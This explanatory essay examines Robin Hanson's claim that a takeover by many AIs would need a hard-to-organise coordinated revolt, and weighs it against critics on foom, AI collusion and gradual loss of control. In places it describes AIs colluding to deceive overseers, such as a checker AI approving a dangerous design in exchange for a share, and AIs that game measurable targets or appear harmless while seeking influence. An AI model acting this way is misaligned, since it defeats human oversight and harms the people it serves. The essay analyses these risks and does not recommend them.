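# Robin Hanson's argument that an AI takeover would need a rare coordinated revolt

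## The claim and the takeover scenarios it answers

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humans. The economist Robin Hanson argues that where many AIs of similar strength compete, they could take over only through a coordinated revolt, in which many separate agents act together, by force or against the law, to overturn the existing order. Hanson thinks such revolts are hard to organise and notes that people rarely start them today.

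Hanson teaches at George Mason University and is best known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which software emulations of human brains do most of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky first tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he turned to warning about it once he saw how hard such a system might be to control.

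Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Foom is a very fast, local rise in one AI's abilities that leaves it stronger than everyone else combined. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Yudkowsky and others developed the foom story in mailing lists, white papers and blog posts, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson recalled Yudkowsky arguing that foom would happen so fast, and in so concentrated a place, that nobody could do much once it began. Any useful work therefore had to be done beforehand, and since nobody knew when foom would begin, the work had to start at once. Hanson agreed that this followed from the scenario, but he thought the scenario much less likely than Yudkowsky did, though still possible.

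### One AI, or many together

In one takeover scenario, called foom, a single AI outgrows all its rivals, human and artificial, and then does as it likes. In the other, many AIs, none of them able to beat the rest, turn on humans together.

Hanson described both scenarios in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, an Overcoming Bias post of June 2022. He wrote that Yudkowsky mostly pictures a world of weak and slowly improving computers in which one uncontrolled super-smart AGI suddenly appears. Yudkowsky's alternative, which Hanson called quite implausible, is that all AGIs would naturally coordinate and merge into a single system, which would remove the checks that competition provides.

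Hanson's claim about revolts answers only the many-AI route. He expects competition to keep AIs tolerable, because rivals of similar strength can oppose or replace any agent, which limits what it can do to others. Armies are limited in this way by other armies, and employers by workers who can leave. To escape these limits, the AIs would have to stop checking one another and combine, and Hanson argues that such a revolt is hard to organise. That difficulty would not slow an AI that had become stronger than the rest of the world after a foom, because it would not need partners.

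So Hanson needs a separate argument against foom, and he has one, drawn from the history of innovation. Foom requires extremely lumpy progress, that is, progress that comes in a few large jumps and not in many small steps. Hanson told AI Impacts that innovation is mostly not like this. His most concrete measure was citations to research papers: the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern looks much the same in every field. In *AI Risk, Again*, an Overcoming Bias post of March 2023 he listed further things a foom would need. The venture that made the breakthrough would have to keep others from using it during the whole explosion. Its system would have to become far smarter in nearly every important area, act on goals and plans of its own, and also manage its own enormous internal coordination problems. (Hanson thinks coordination is hard inside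 one large system too, so the theme turns up in both arguments.)

He has put numbers on this. In April 2023 he rated the foom scenario at "much less than one percent", in a passage excerpted by Panickssery (2023), in a link post on *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*. In July 2024 he broke it into seven assumptions during a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and shares most of Yudkowsky's views. By the account in Shapira (2024), *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, the assumptions are:

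- a weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude;
- humans fail to monitor and stop it;
- the improvement covers many domains;
- the system has goals and acts on plans;
- it does not serve its makers;
- its values have moved away from theirs;
- no other AI notices and opposes its grab for power.

If each of the seven had even odds and was independent of the others, the chance of all seven would be 1 in 128, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira disputes the independence, an objection that concerns the scenario of a single dominant AI. Hanson's figure of under one percent is an estimate for foom. He did not derive it by asking how likely many AIs are to revolt together, so it is not his estimate of the chance of a revolt.

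Hanson also expects a smaller kind of trouble, which he does not count as a takeover. An AI that runs a firm might stop answering to the investors, or an AI that runs an army might stop answering to the government. Hanson calls these coups and compares them with human coups. Such a coup gives an AI control of one organisation but leaves other organisations in place.

### Why a revolt is a coordination problem

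In a coordination problem, each agent would gain by acting only if enough others act too, and none can be sure they will. For example, suppose ten workers all want a raise. If at least six strike, the employer gives the strikers the raise, but if fewer do, the employer fires the strikers.

If one of them strikes, she needs at least five of the other nine to join her. If she thinks each of the nine has a 30 percent chance of striking, independently of the rest, then the chance that five or more will strike is about 10 percent, and she will very probably lose her job by striking. If she puts each colleague's chance at 70 percent, her chance of success is about 90 percent. She wants the raise equally in both cases, and only her guess about the others has changed. The others are also guessing about her. Ten people with the same grievance may therefore all strike or all stay at work, and either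 outcome is stable once everyone expects it.

An AI might stand to gain from a revolt and still not join because it doubts that enough others would. This example is not Hanson's, but it fits his claim. To predict a revolt, one would then need a reason to think AIs could count on each other, as well as evidence that many of them have goals at odds with ours. The claim is vulnerable here, because AIs that could reliably verify each other's intentions would have little trouble coordinating, and some of Hanson's critics expect them to be able to do so.

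### Where Hanson makes the claim

Hanson developed the claim over several years, and it does not appear in the 2019 interview. AI Impacts' summary of his views at the top of the transcript covers timelines, lumpiness and the case for waiting, but not revolts. In the interview, Hanson said that people seemed to be moving away from foom without offering many other reasons for early work on AI safety. The one alternative he discussed came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Hanson had read Christiano as warning that agents get harder to control as they get smarter, and answered that the economics literature on agents does not show this. Christiano replied that this had not been his point, which Hanson said left him "baffled".

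Hanson had set out the main parts of his argument by June 2022. In his Overcoming Bias post that month, he described AIs taking over human roles one at a time, under the same competition that restrains humans in those roles. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would quickly notice and replace it. He ended his case by writing that, of the machine learning systems of the day, "none seem remotely inclined to mount a coup". That was five months before the release of ChatGPT, and those systems could do very little on their own initiative, so their behavior is weak evidence about AIs that run firms.

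His shortest version of the claim is in the comments under *[Linkpost] Robin Hanson*, a LessWrong thread about the same post. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, had argued there that AIs would gang up on humans much as humans once ganged up on horses. Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would get powerful, but he doubted they would "naturally form a coalition of them against us". He added that horses coordinate terribly compared with humans, and that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society with each human serving a particular horse. By saying "naturally", Hanson rejected the idea that such a coalition is the default, but left room for one that somebody works hard to build.

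*AI Risk, Again* followed on 3 March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. Hanson argued that leaders of organisations already skim off gains at the expense of owners and customers, and that competition between organisations keeps this bearable. With AIs in charge, the losses might be two or four times larger, which he judged tolerable. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup from time to time, but humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world. The argument assumes that the coups are separate events. If a great many happened at once and in concert, the small size of each venture would no longer limit the harm. Hanson turned to that case a month later.

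He did so in the Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, his main text on revolt. The essay asks whether we should worry about a violent AI revolution and distinguishes a mild version from a bad one. In the mild version, AIs free themselves from slavery and leave most other property alone. In the bad version, which he calls "grabbier", a coalition of AIs and their allies also seizes other people's assets, and most humans might starve or die by violence.

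Hanson's essay mentions the difficulty of coordination in only a few words, though people who summarise the essay tend to base the whole argument on it. He writes that those who start a grabby revolution should fear that a first one, "which is hard to coordinate", might make it easier to stage later ones that target them. His argument relies more on that fear and on the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval. He does not explain in the essay why coordination is hard, or whether it would be as hard for AIs as for people.

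The July 2024 debate with Shapira appears to be the latest time Hanson set out his full position. Shapira (2024) announced it on 10 July in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, giving Hanson's probability of doom as under 1 percent and his own as around 50 percent. Shapira described an AI so much smarter than humanity that it could manipulate everybody on the internet at once. Hanson replied that this might follow "if there was only one of them", but not with billions of AIs at similar levels, because other people would have AIs too and use them to protect themselves.

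In the debate, Hanson also said that one of the biggest risks is that humans will treat AIs as a separate category and build separate legal, financial and political systems for them. AIs with few ties to humans might then be less reluctant to disrupt human society once they became more powerful. He wants humans and AIs to mix and share the same systems, which he calls the best general strategy in human history for limiting harm between groups. The safety he expects from a world of many AIs therefore depends partly on what humans do. Beyond that, he advised waiting for concrete systems, testing and monitoring them, and watching for a jump in the rate at which AI takes over jobs.

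More recently, Hanson seems to have turned his attention elsewhere. In *Robin Hanson*, an undated interview for the podcast The Trajectory, Faggella presents him as warning that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. That warning concerns human culture and doesn't change the view of AI revolts he held in July 2024.

### What Hanson grants

Hanson expects AI to take a long time to become capable, though he is sometimes taken to believe it will stay weak. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, and in 2024 he still found it "not at all crazy" that humans would be better than AIs at some jobs in 2100. His claim about revolt concerns what many capable AIs would do whenever they arrive, so a reader who thinks these dates are badly wrong can still accept it.

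Hanson concedes nearly everything about the eventual abilities of AI. He told Shapira that our descendants, among whom he counts AIs, will be "vastly more capable than us in an enormous number of ways". In the March 2023 post, he wrote that an economy dominated by AI might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

He also conceded that AIs could gain wealth and power relative to humans. In the Quillette essay he wrote that AIs' relative wealth might gradually rise without violence if they prove more patient, more productive or better protected from theft, though he did not predict outright that they would come to own most wealth. He accepted that humans might no longer be central to running civilisation, and acknowledged that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earn their place fairly. He also took seriously a sudden shift to an AI economy,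 in which AIs and the owners of AI-related assets would do well and almost everyone else would lose most of their wealth. Without enough charity, he wrote, most humans might starve. His remedy was insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. None of these outcomes requires a revolt, so his argument that revolts are unlikely does not rule them out.

Hanson accepts that AIs might revolt, and that they might act strangely in unusual situations and deceptively when they can get away with it, as humans do. He writes that grabby revolutions have happened before and "remain possible, with or without AI". Any coalition might attempt one if it thinks it temporarily has a sufficient majority of force.

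## Hanson's case that a revolt by many AIs is unlikely

Hanson has never set this argument out as a list. Pieced together from two blog posts and the Quillette essay, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many organisations will supply AIs, and the best AI in each area will have rivals of similar ability. In the Quillette essay, Hanson calls this the most likely future.
2. Those rivals will limit the harm any one AI can do, and humans will have AI advisers of their own. This comes from the June 2022 post on Overcoming Bias.
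3. When an owner loses control of an AI, the result will resemble a coup in a firm or an army, which rarely threatens outsiders. Hanson makes the comparison in the 2022 post and the essay, and again in the March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias.
4. To take over the world, AIs would therefore need a broad coalition. Hanson implies this in the essay, where he attributes a grabby revolution to "a coalition of many AIs and their allies".
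5. Punishment, disapproval, the difficulty of coordinating and the fear of later revolts usually deter such coalitions. This is also from the essay.

He concludes that many AIs could take over together but probably won't.

### Competition and coups

Hanson's confidence in competition comes from watching organisations. His 2022 post says that firms and governments are far more intelligent than any individual, yet people don't seem much worse off for having let them take over so many roles. His Quillette essay argues similarly that teams of advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades, and that people cope because they hear many competing persuaders and trust other teams to advise them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because firms and governments consist of humans, who can quit, leak or refuse an order. An organisation staffed by AIs would lack that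 check unless someone built it in.

Hanson admits that an AI in charge of a firm or an army might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies, but he thinks the damage would fall mainly on those owners. If you lose control of your firm, he writes, "I'm not especially threatened". Cars, planes and nuclear plants worry him a bit more because they can hurt bystanders, and for those he relies on liability insurance. This is reasonable for firms but much less so for armies, since neighbouring countries have good reason to fear an army that has stopped obeying its government, and no insurer could cover a war.

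### AIs that free themselves and AIs that rob

Hanson thinks humans would lose little in the mild revolution of the Quillette essay, in which AIs only free themselves, because competition from copies would leave each AI worth little to its owner. Suppose an AI costs $1.00 an hour to run and earns $1.50. Anyone with access to the hardware can gain 50 cents an hour by running another copy, so people run more copies, which compete for work and push the wage down until it is barely above the running cost, say at $1.02. An owner who then frees an AI gives up two cents an hour. The free AI still has to pay for hardware and electricity, so the humans who own the chips, power stations and land keep collecting that money.

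The mechanism depends on the competition that Hanson assumes throughout. A company with the only AI able to do some job could limit the number of copies to keep the wage high, and it would lose a great deal if that AI left. The argument is also reassuring mainly for people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and Hanson himself says that almost everyone alive today owns neither.

Hanson thinks the danger of a grabby revolution exists without AI too. His example is retirees, who own a lot and produce little. Working adults could kill them all and take their property, yet nobody organises this. Humans in an AI economy would be in a similar position, so whatever protects retirees now might protect humans then.

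### Why the law might hold without altruism

One answer is that workers don't want to kill old people, many of whom are their own parents, while AIs might have no such scruples. Hanson replies that developers will make AIs think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into jobs shaped for humans. He puts more weight on his claim that economists don't see morality as the main reason people rarely break laws or start grabby revolutions. He writes that they credit punishment and disapproval, and he adds the rebels' fear that a later revolt will target them.

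Hanson had made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that someone choosing a country to retire in would care much more about whether its residents kept theft and violence in check than about their values. He argued that humans will be in a similar position once robots are vastly more capable than people. Their best protection, in his view, is for robots to keep the peace with humans under the same law that robots use among themselves, because robots would then find it hard to break that law without damaging something they need.

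Hanson gives no numbers for the fear that one revolt will lead to another, but a hypothetical example can illustrate it. Suppose 100 equally strong agents have one unit of wealth each. Sixty of them rob the other forty, and the fighting destroys 30 percent of all wealth. The sixty now share 70 units, about 1.17 each, so they have gained. But their revolt has also shown that a majority can take what it likes. If 36 of the sixty then rob the other 24, with the same rate of destruction, the 36 end up with about 1.36 units each and the 24 with nothing. A rebel who cannot tell in advance which group she will be in has a 60 percent chance of getting 1.36 units, which averages about 0.82, less than the one unit she started with. With these numbers, joining the first revolt lowers her expected wealth if the chance of a second is above roughly 48 percent.

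The result depends on fighting destroying wealth and on rebels not knowing where they would stand in the next round. If fighting destroyed nothing, the sixty would average 1.67 units however many rounds followed, because robbery only moves wealth around, and only the fear of ending up with nothing would deter them. An agent who is sure of being among the strongest 36 has little to fear. AIs would also be unafraid if they all regarded humans as a special case who could be robbed once without setting a precedent.

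The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different problem with an earlier version of the argument. Hanson had written in *The Age of Em* that emulated humans, or ems, may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans if the two groups share legal, financial and political systems. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans, the chance over a human year, or about a hundred generations, would be around 40 percent. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry.

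Caplan's calculation assumes that the chance of revolt is independent and equal in each generation, but a peace that has already lasted fifty generations may be more stable than this implies. The objection still applies to any fast AI, because a revolt that is very unlikely in one AI generation could still be likely within a human lifetime.

### What Hanson says about slaves

In the Quillette essay, Hanson brings up slavery as a warning; he does not argue that AIs will seldom revolt because slaves seldom did. If humans enslave AIs and the AIs revolt, he writes, the revolt could cause "great death and destruction" and poison relations between humans and their AI descendants. He therefore advises against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it. With wages near subsistence, freeing AIs would cost little, and perhaps nothing if free AIs work harder. He thinks the main danger is that fear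 will stop humans from freeing them.

Hanson calls grabby revolutions by humans today rare, though he adds that they have happened. He does not call slave revolts rare in that essay, in the 2009, 2022 and 2023 posts, or in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, his 2016 review of the economic literature on slavery. In that review, he lists rebellion among the costs of keeping slaves, along with theft, escape and sabotage, and notes that owners who worked slaves to death provoked more revolts.

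The review would be weak evidence for a claim about frequency in any case. Hanson called it quick, and Bradley Hansen disputed several of its facts in the blog post *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). For example, Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the US South, while Bradley Hansen gave figures from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina.

Caplan comes closer to saying that slaves would not revolt. He wrote on the blog Bet On It that there is "little reason to fear organized rebellion" by ems, because owners would breed them for docility like farm animals. Caplan expects ems to be slaves. Hanson doubts that most would be, because he thinks threats of pain work badly in complex jobs that require initiative. On Econlib, Caplan countered with the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, worked under threat of death and built the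 bomb quickly. If Caplan is right that threats can motivate such work, firms will have a commercial reason to keep their most capable AIs enslaved, and Hanson's advice will be harder to follow than he suggests.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Guive Assadi has developed the point about incentives into a proposal. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), which cites Hanson's 2009 post, he argues that AIs should be able to earn wages and own property. AIs with assets would then have a stake in the legal system that also protects human assets.

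His main example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the constitution and the force to take all of that property. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure on that scale would make everybody else's property insecure. People who fear they may be next stop working and investing, so even the winners find less to buy. A first revolt could therefore impoverish the rebels even if no second one came, a danger Hanson does not mention in the Quillette essay.

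Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a system that protects only AIs. He thinks slavery would make such a switch more likely, because it would give all AIs a shared grievance and make "AIs against humans" the natural line of conflict. He also doubts that slaveholders would guard against revolt well enough. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview for the podcast AXRP, he told Filan about the debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831, in which somebody compared slaveholding to tiger farming, which may be profitable for the farmer but is dangerous for the neighbours. The comparison conflicts with Hanson's view that losing control of an AI is mostly the owner's problem.

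Filan pointed out to Assadi that humans in such an economy might do no useful work. AIs could then rob only the idle, and working AIs would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi answered that AIs will become obsolete too. If progress continues, today's working AI will one day live off its savings as humans do, so it should not want a rule that anyone may kill the useless.

Filan then imagined a top group of AIs, making up 60 percent of the workforce, that would never become obsolete. Assadi said they would still have to fear a general strike by the other 40 percent. Filan replied that the top group could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of itself on them, a temptation that human conquerors don't have. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might destroy their own hardware first, and both agreed that how easily they could do so was an open question. The threat of a strike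 therefore protects humans only as long as the strongest AIs still need the weaker ones, or at least cannot easily replace them.

### Who enforces the law, and who keeps a bargain

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) objects that Hanson takes too much for granted about the law, because the legal and social incentives that protect humans may no longer bind AIs that hold "most of the hard power". The law deters thieves because the police are stronger than they are, but if AIs run the police and the army, humans would need other AIs to punish a coalition of AIs. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer from developers training AIs to fit the human economy that those AIs will have values like ours. So he does not accept human-like values as a fallback if the law fails.

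One commenter under the essay defended Hanson by comparing AIs to smart people, who could band together and defeat everyone else but don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from acting as one. Another commenter answered that this assumes many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the result might look the same to humans whether or not the AIs had united. That objection seems right but incomplete. Divided AIs would have reason to enforce the law against each other, but they would enforce it on behalf of humans only if they expected to gain by it. Hanson's main reason to think they would is the fear that one revolt would lead to others.

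Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, worries about bargains between humans and AIs. His paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a standard model of war that at first seems to favour peace. Two sides divide a pot worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AIs win with probability *p*, they expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4, so any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

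The deal can still collapse if one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. Suppose the AIs would have a 10 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance next year, that war again destroys a fifth of the pot, and that whoever wins this year keeps what is left for both years. These numbers are invented to illustrate Goldstein's reasoning. Humans who fight now can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each year, or 1.44 in all. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot this year and 0.28 next year, or 1.28 in all, because the AIs could by then get 0.72 by fighting and would accept no less. Humans therefore do better to attack at once. The AIs could promise to demand less next year, but nothing would force them to keep that promise. AIs that expect the humans to attack may strike first.

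Hanson's deterrents, punishment and the fear that one revolt will lead to more, are weaker in this case. They discourage agents who revolt for gain, but here each side fights because it expects to lose more by waiting.

Hanson can answer that power will not shift so abruptly. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift, so much depends on whether AI progress comes in large jumps. Hanson could also object that the model treats all AIs as one party. Goldstein thinks AIs could build up to collective action in steps, beginning with strikes at the companies that employ them, and that even poorly coordinated AIs might fight a guerrilla war inside a weak state. He considers the enslavement of AIs within existing states perhaps the most likely scenario and a powerful incentive for civil war, which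 is close to Hanson's warning.

Goldstein's remedies include giving AIs property and contract rights, so that humans and AIs both gain from trade and have more to lose by fighting. He also suggests building AIs on many different designs, so that they have more trouble acting together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty fails to overpower one man with six bullets because its members cannot coordinate. Unlike Hanson, who relies on ordinary competition to keep AIs divided, Goldstein wants developers to keep them divided deliberately.

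## Replies that one AI is enough, or that AIs would combine easily

Hanson's deterrents matter only if an AI needs partners to take over and has trouble finding them. Yudkowsky thinks a single AI might become strong enough to act alone, and that several AIs of similar strength would reach a deal at humanity's expense. Other critics, including Paul Christiano, think humans could lose control without any plot.

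### One AI could be enough

Yudkowsky's case for foom relies on the evolution of the brain. He has argued that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. If better algorithms made that much difference once, a developer who found the next improvement might end up with a machine far more capable than anyone else's.

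Humans would struggle to stop such a machine by inspecting its plans. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines showing an air conditioner's design to somebody in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the air conditioner relies on physics they don't know.

Hanson answers that innovation has historically come mostly in small steps. Humans did displace earlier species, but in his Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he attributes this to those species' inability to share innovations. In the debate with Shapira, he said humanity's superpower was culture, meaning the ability to copy useful behaviour from others, and gave it more credit than brain size.

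Shapira replied in his commentary on the debate that copying other physicists would not have produced the theory of relativity. He added that a single AI could spread an innovation among its own parts in under a millisecond. So even if the spread of ideas drives growth, as Hanson says, one machine might both invent ideas and spread them. Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* supports Hanson's view of human history, since it credits our success mainly to passing on knowledge. But an AI trained on much of what humans have written starts out with a large part of their culture, so the book is less useful for predicting what one AI could do.

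In a June 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that progress is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but the lumps average out across a broad one. For example, an economy might have 100 fields of equal size, each with a one-in-ten chance per year of a breakthrough that doubles its output. Any one field may go years without growth and then double, but the whole economy will probably grow by 7 to 13 percent in the first year. The lumps average out this way only if the breakthroughs are independent. Yudkowsky expects a breakthrough in general intelligence, which would affect all 100 fields at once. Hanson doubts that there is any such "lumpy conceptual essence" to being better at things.

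### Are the seven assumptions independent?

The 0.8 percent figure for Hanson's seven assumptions also depends on their being independent, and Shapira objects that some of them make others more likely. For example, humans may be unlikely to miss a dangerous AI in general, but they are much more likely to miss one that improves by orders of magnitude in a short time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of someone discovering a far better general algorithm. If they do, each of the seven assumptions has a 90 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a chance of about 33 percent. Each assumption still has even odds overall, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 is about 0.5. But all seven now hold together about 14 percent of the time, nearly all of it from the case where the discovery happens (0.3 × 0.9⁷). That is 18 times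 Hanson's figure, with the same odds on each assumption.

Hanson accepted that a common cause would change the result, and asked Shapira to name one. Shapira named the discovery in the example, an algorithm much better than the brain at achieving goals of any kind. Hanson did not see why the ability to achieve goals should be separable from the economy's general capacity.

He had also argued in an earlier exchange that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the start of its rapid growth, because the AI becomes superintelligent only after that growth. One participant answered that an AI wouldn't need superintelligence to go unnoticed, because developers don't know what their models can do during training, and often not for some time afterwards. That seems right to me, but an owner who misses the early signs may still have time to act on later ones.

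Hanson told Shapira that people could see earlier accelerations in growth as they happened, and that the next one would take perhaps five years, not a weekend. Shapira doubts that seeing it would be enough. He compares humans to tigers during the Industrial Revolution. The tigers had a few decades to react to the growth of the human economy but could adapt only by natural selection, over hundreds of thousands of years. Humans adapt faster, but Shapira expects the job figures Hanson would watch to come too late for them as well.

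### Deals that leave humans out

Yudkowsky expects the AIs to combine even if none pulls ahead. Item 34 of *AGI Ruin* describes a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humans out, because humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences and so can't take part in their agreements.

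Item 35 concerns plans to make AIs police each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can confirm from the designer's code that the commitment is binding, it gains by approving a dangerous design, and the human supervisors see only that the design passed.

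Reading each other's code would help AIs coordinate a revolt because they would no longer have to guess who would join. Among the ten workers who need six strikers to win a raise, six could strike without fear if each could prove that they would strike provided five others had made the same commitment. The proof needn't be perfect, because a striker's chance of success rises steeply with the chance that each of the others will join.

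*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that AIs would combine so easily. An AI's values may not be an explicit formula that it could merge with another's, and an AI might deceive others about which code it is running. Yudkowsky also applies his claim only to AIs advanced enough to reason about each other's code, so it doesn't cover less capable AIs in the years before that.

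Yudkowsky published the list on 5 June 2022, and Hanson dismissed the idea in a post later that month without giving a reason. Hanson wrote of AGIs merging into a single system. That fits item 35, which says that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one, better than item 34, which requires only cooperation. Twenty AIs could cooperate to exclude humans while keeping separate goals. Yudkowsky does not seem to have taken the matter up with Hanson again. Shapira wrote after the 2024 debate that he thought Yudkowsky had "thrown in the towel" on debating Hanson.

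Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky's side in the LessWrong thread. He argued that AIs with only human-level coordination skills would probably still attempt a coup once they had a high chance of success. He granted that most of the AIs might instead side with humans against one of them. But the winners would then face the same choice again, and as AIs gained power, humans would become more of a burden than a help to any alliance. He also suggested that rival factions might never form, because the AIs might be copies of one model or products of similar training. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* also predicts that AIs would ally in Hanson's world of many similarly capable AIs.

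### Numbers and the cost of organising

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could win if there were enough of them. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power needed for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the AIs could earn money to rent hardware for more copies.

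Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would balance each other. He answers that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. He openly assumes that willingness, and says little about how the AIs would organise beyond suggesting that they could email each other. He estimates how strong a united AI side would be, and Hanson can accept that estimate while still doubting that the AIs would unite.

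Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, disputes that AIs would act as one. He thinks coordination depends mostly on communicating and synchronising effort efficiently, and that clever reasoning about other agents' decisions does little to make this easier. Large organisations face the same difficulty, which is one reason firms don't grow without limit. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could respond. He also doubts that copies of an AI would automatically side with each other, since developers adapt models in different ways and each copy might care about its own fate.

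Barnett still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and considered it more likely in the very long run. His argument relies on people acting on what they see. One critic pointed out that people have long known about the harms of climate change and have still found it hard to limit them.

### Losing control without a plot

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a loss of control that needs no agreement among AIs. It begins with AIs pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police system trained to reduce complaints might learn to suppress them, and a company's AI might raise profits by manipulating customers. People fix the early cases, but as the systems grow more complex, people need AIs to find and fix the faults, and those AIs also pursue measurable targets.

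Some AIs may also come to seek influence for its own sake. While humans can still punish them, their best strategy is to be useful and look harmless, so training would reward them along with the honest ones. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster could then disrupt many systems at once. Some AIs would stop cooperating, which would make the crisis worse and give others reason to stop too, until humans could no longer recover. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

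The crisis removes the need for a conspiracy, because each AI can see that punishment has become unlikely and can expect others to see it too. The result could look much like a revolt, even though nobody had organised it. Hanson's comparison with coups in single firms offers little reassurance here, because it assumes that the rest of the world is still working normally. A commenter under Christiano's post warned that readers might wrongly picture a bloodless decline, when AIs in control of armies could take over by force.

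Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear doesn't fit the economics of agents, the people we pay to act for us. An agent who knows things its employer doesn't can earn extra pay, which economists call agency rent, and the employer gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value and the employer loses 20 of them. With an agent twice as productive, the employer would lose 40 units out of 200 and keep 160, up from 80. Christiano would be right only if the losses grew by more than the value produced, leaving the employer worse off.

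Hanson noted that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, yet find only modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubted that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that advisers sometimes depose young rulers, and that economists seldom count this among agency problems. A commenter replied that such cases matter only if child rulers are deposed more often than adult ones.

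*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a study written with Tom Davidson, examined Hanson's objection and found principal-agent models of limited use. They rarely include agents more intelligent than their employers, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. The study still considered them the best available way to estimate how much wealth AIs might accumulate. Hanson responded that some models do pair fully rational agents with less rational employers, and that these don't show huge extra rents. But such models generally assume that both sides will honour the contract, and an army that ignores its orders has broken it.

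Hanson himself says agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when extreme outcomes are a threat, and when they can easily coordinate. His reply to Christiano therefore depends on how strong his case is that AIs would find coordination hard.

### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without even a sudden crisis. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs do the work, companies and governments can prosper while most people have little to offer them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say.

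People might stay rich for a long time while this happened. Suppose, for illustration, that humans begin with all the income, and that their income grows by 10 percent a year while an economy run by AIs doubles every year. After ten years, humans would have 2.6 times their original income but only about a quarter of one percent of the total. They could then struggle to outbid AIs for land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues think even basic necessities might become unaffordable.

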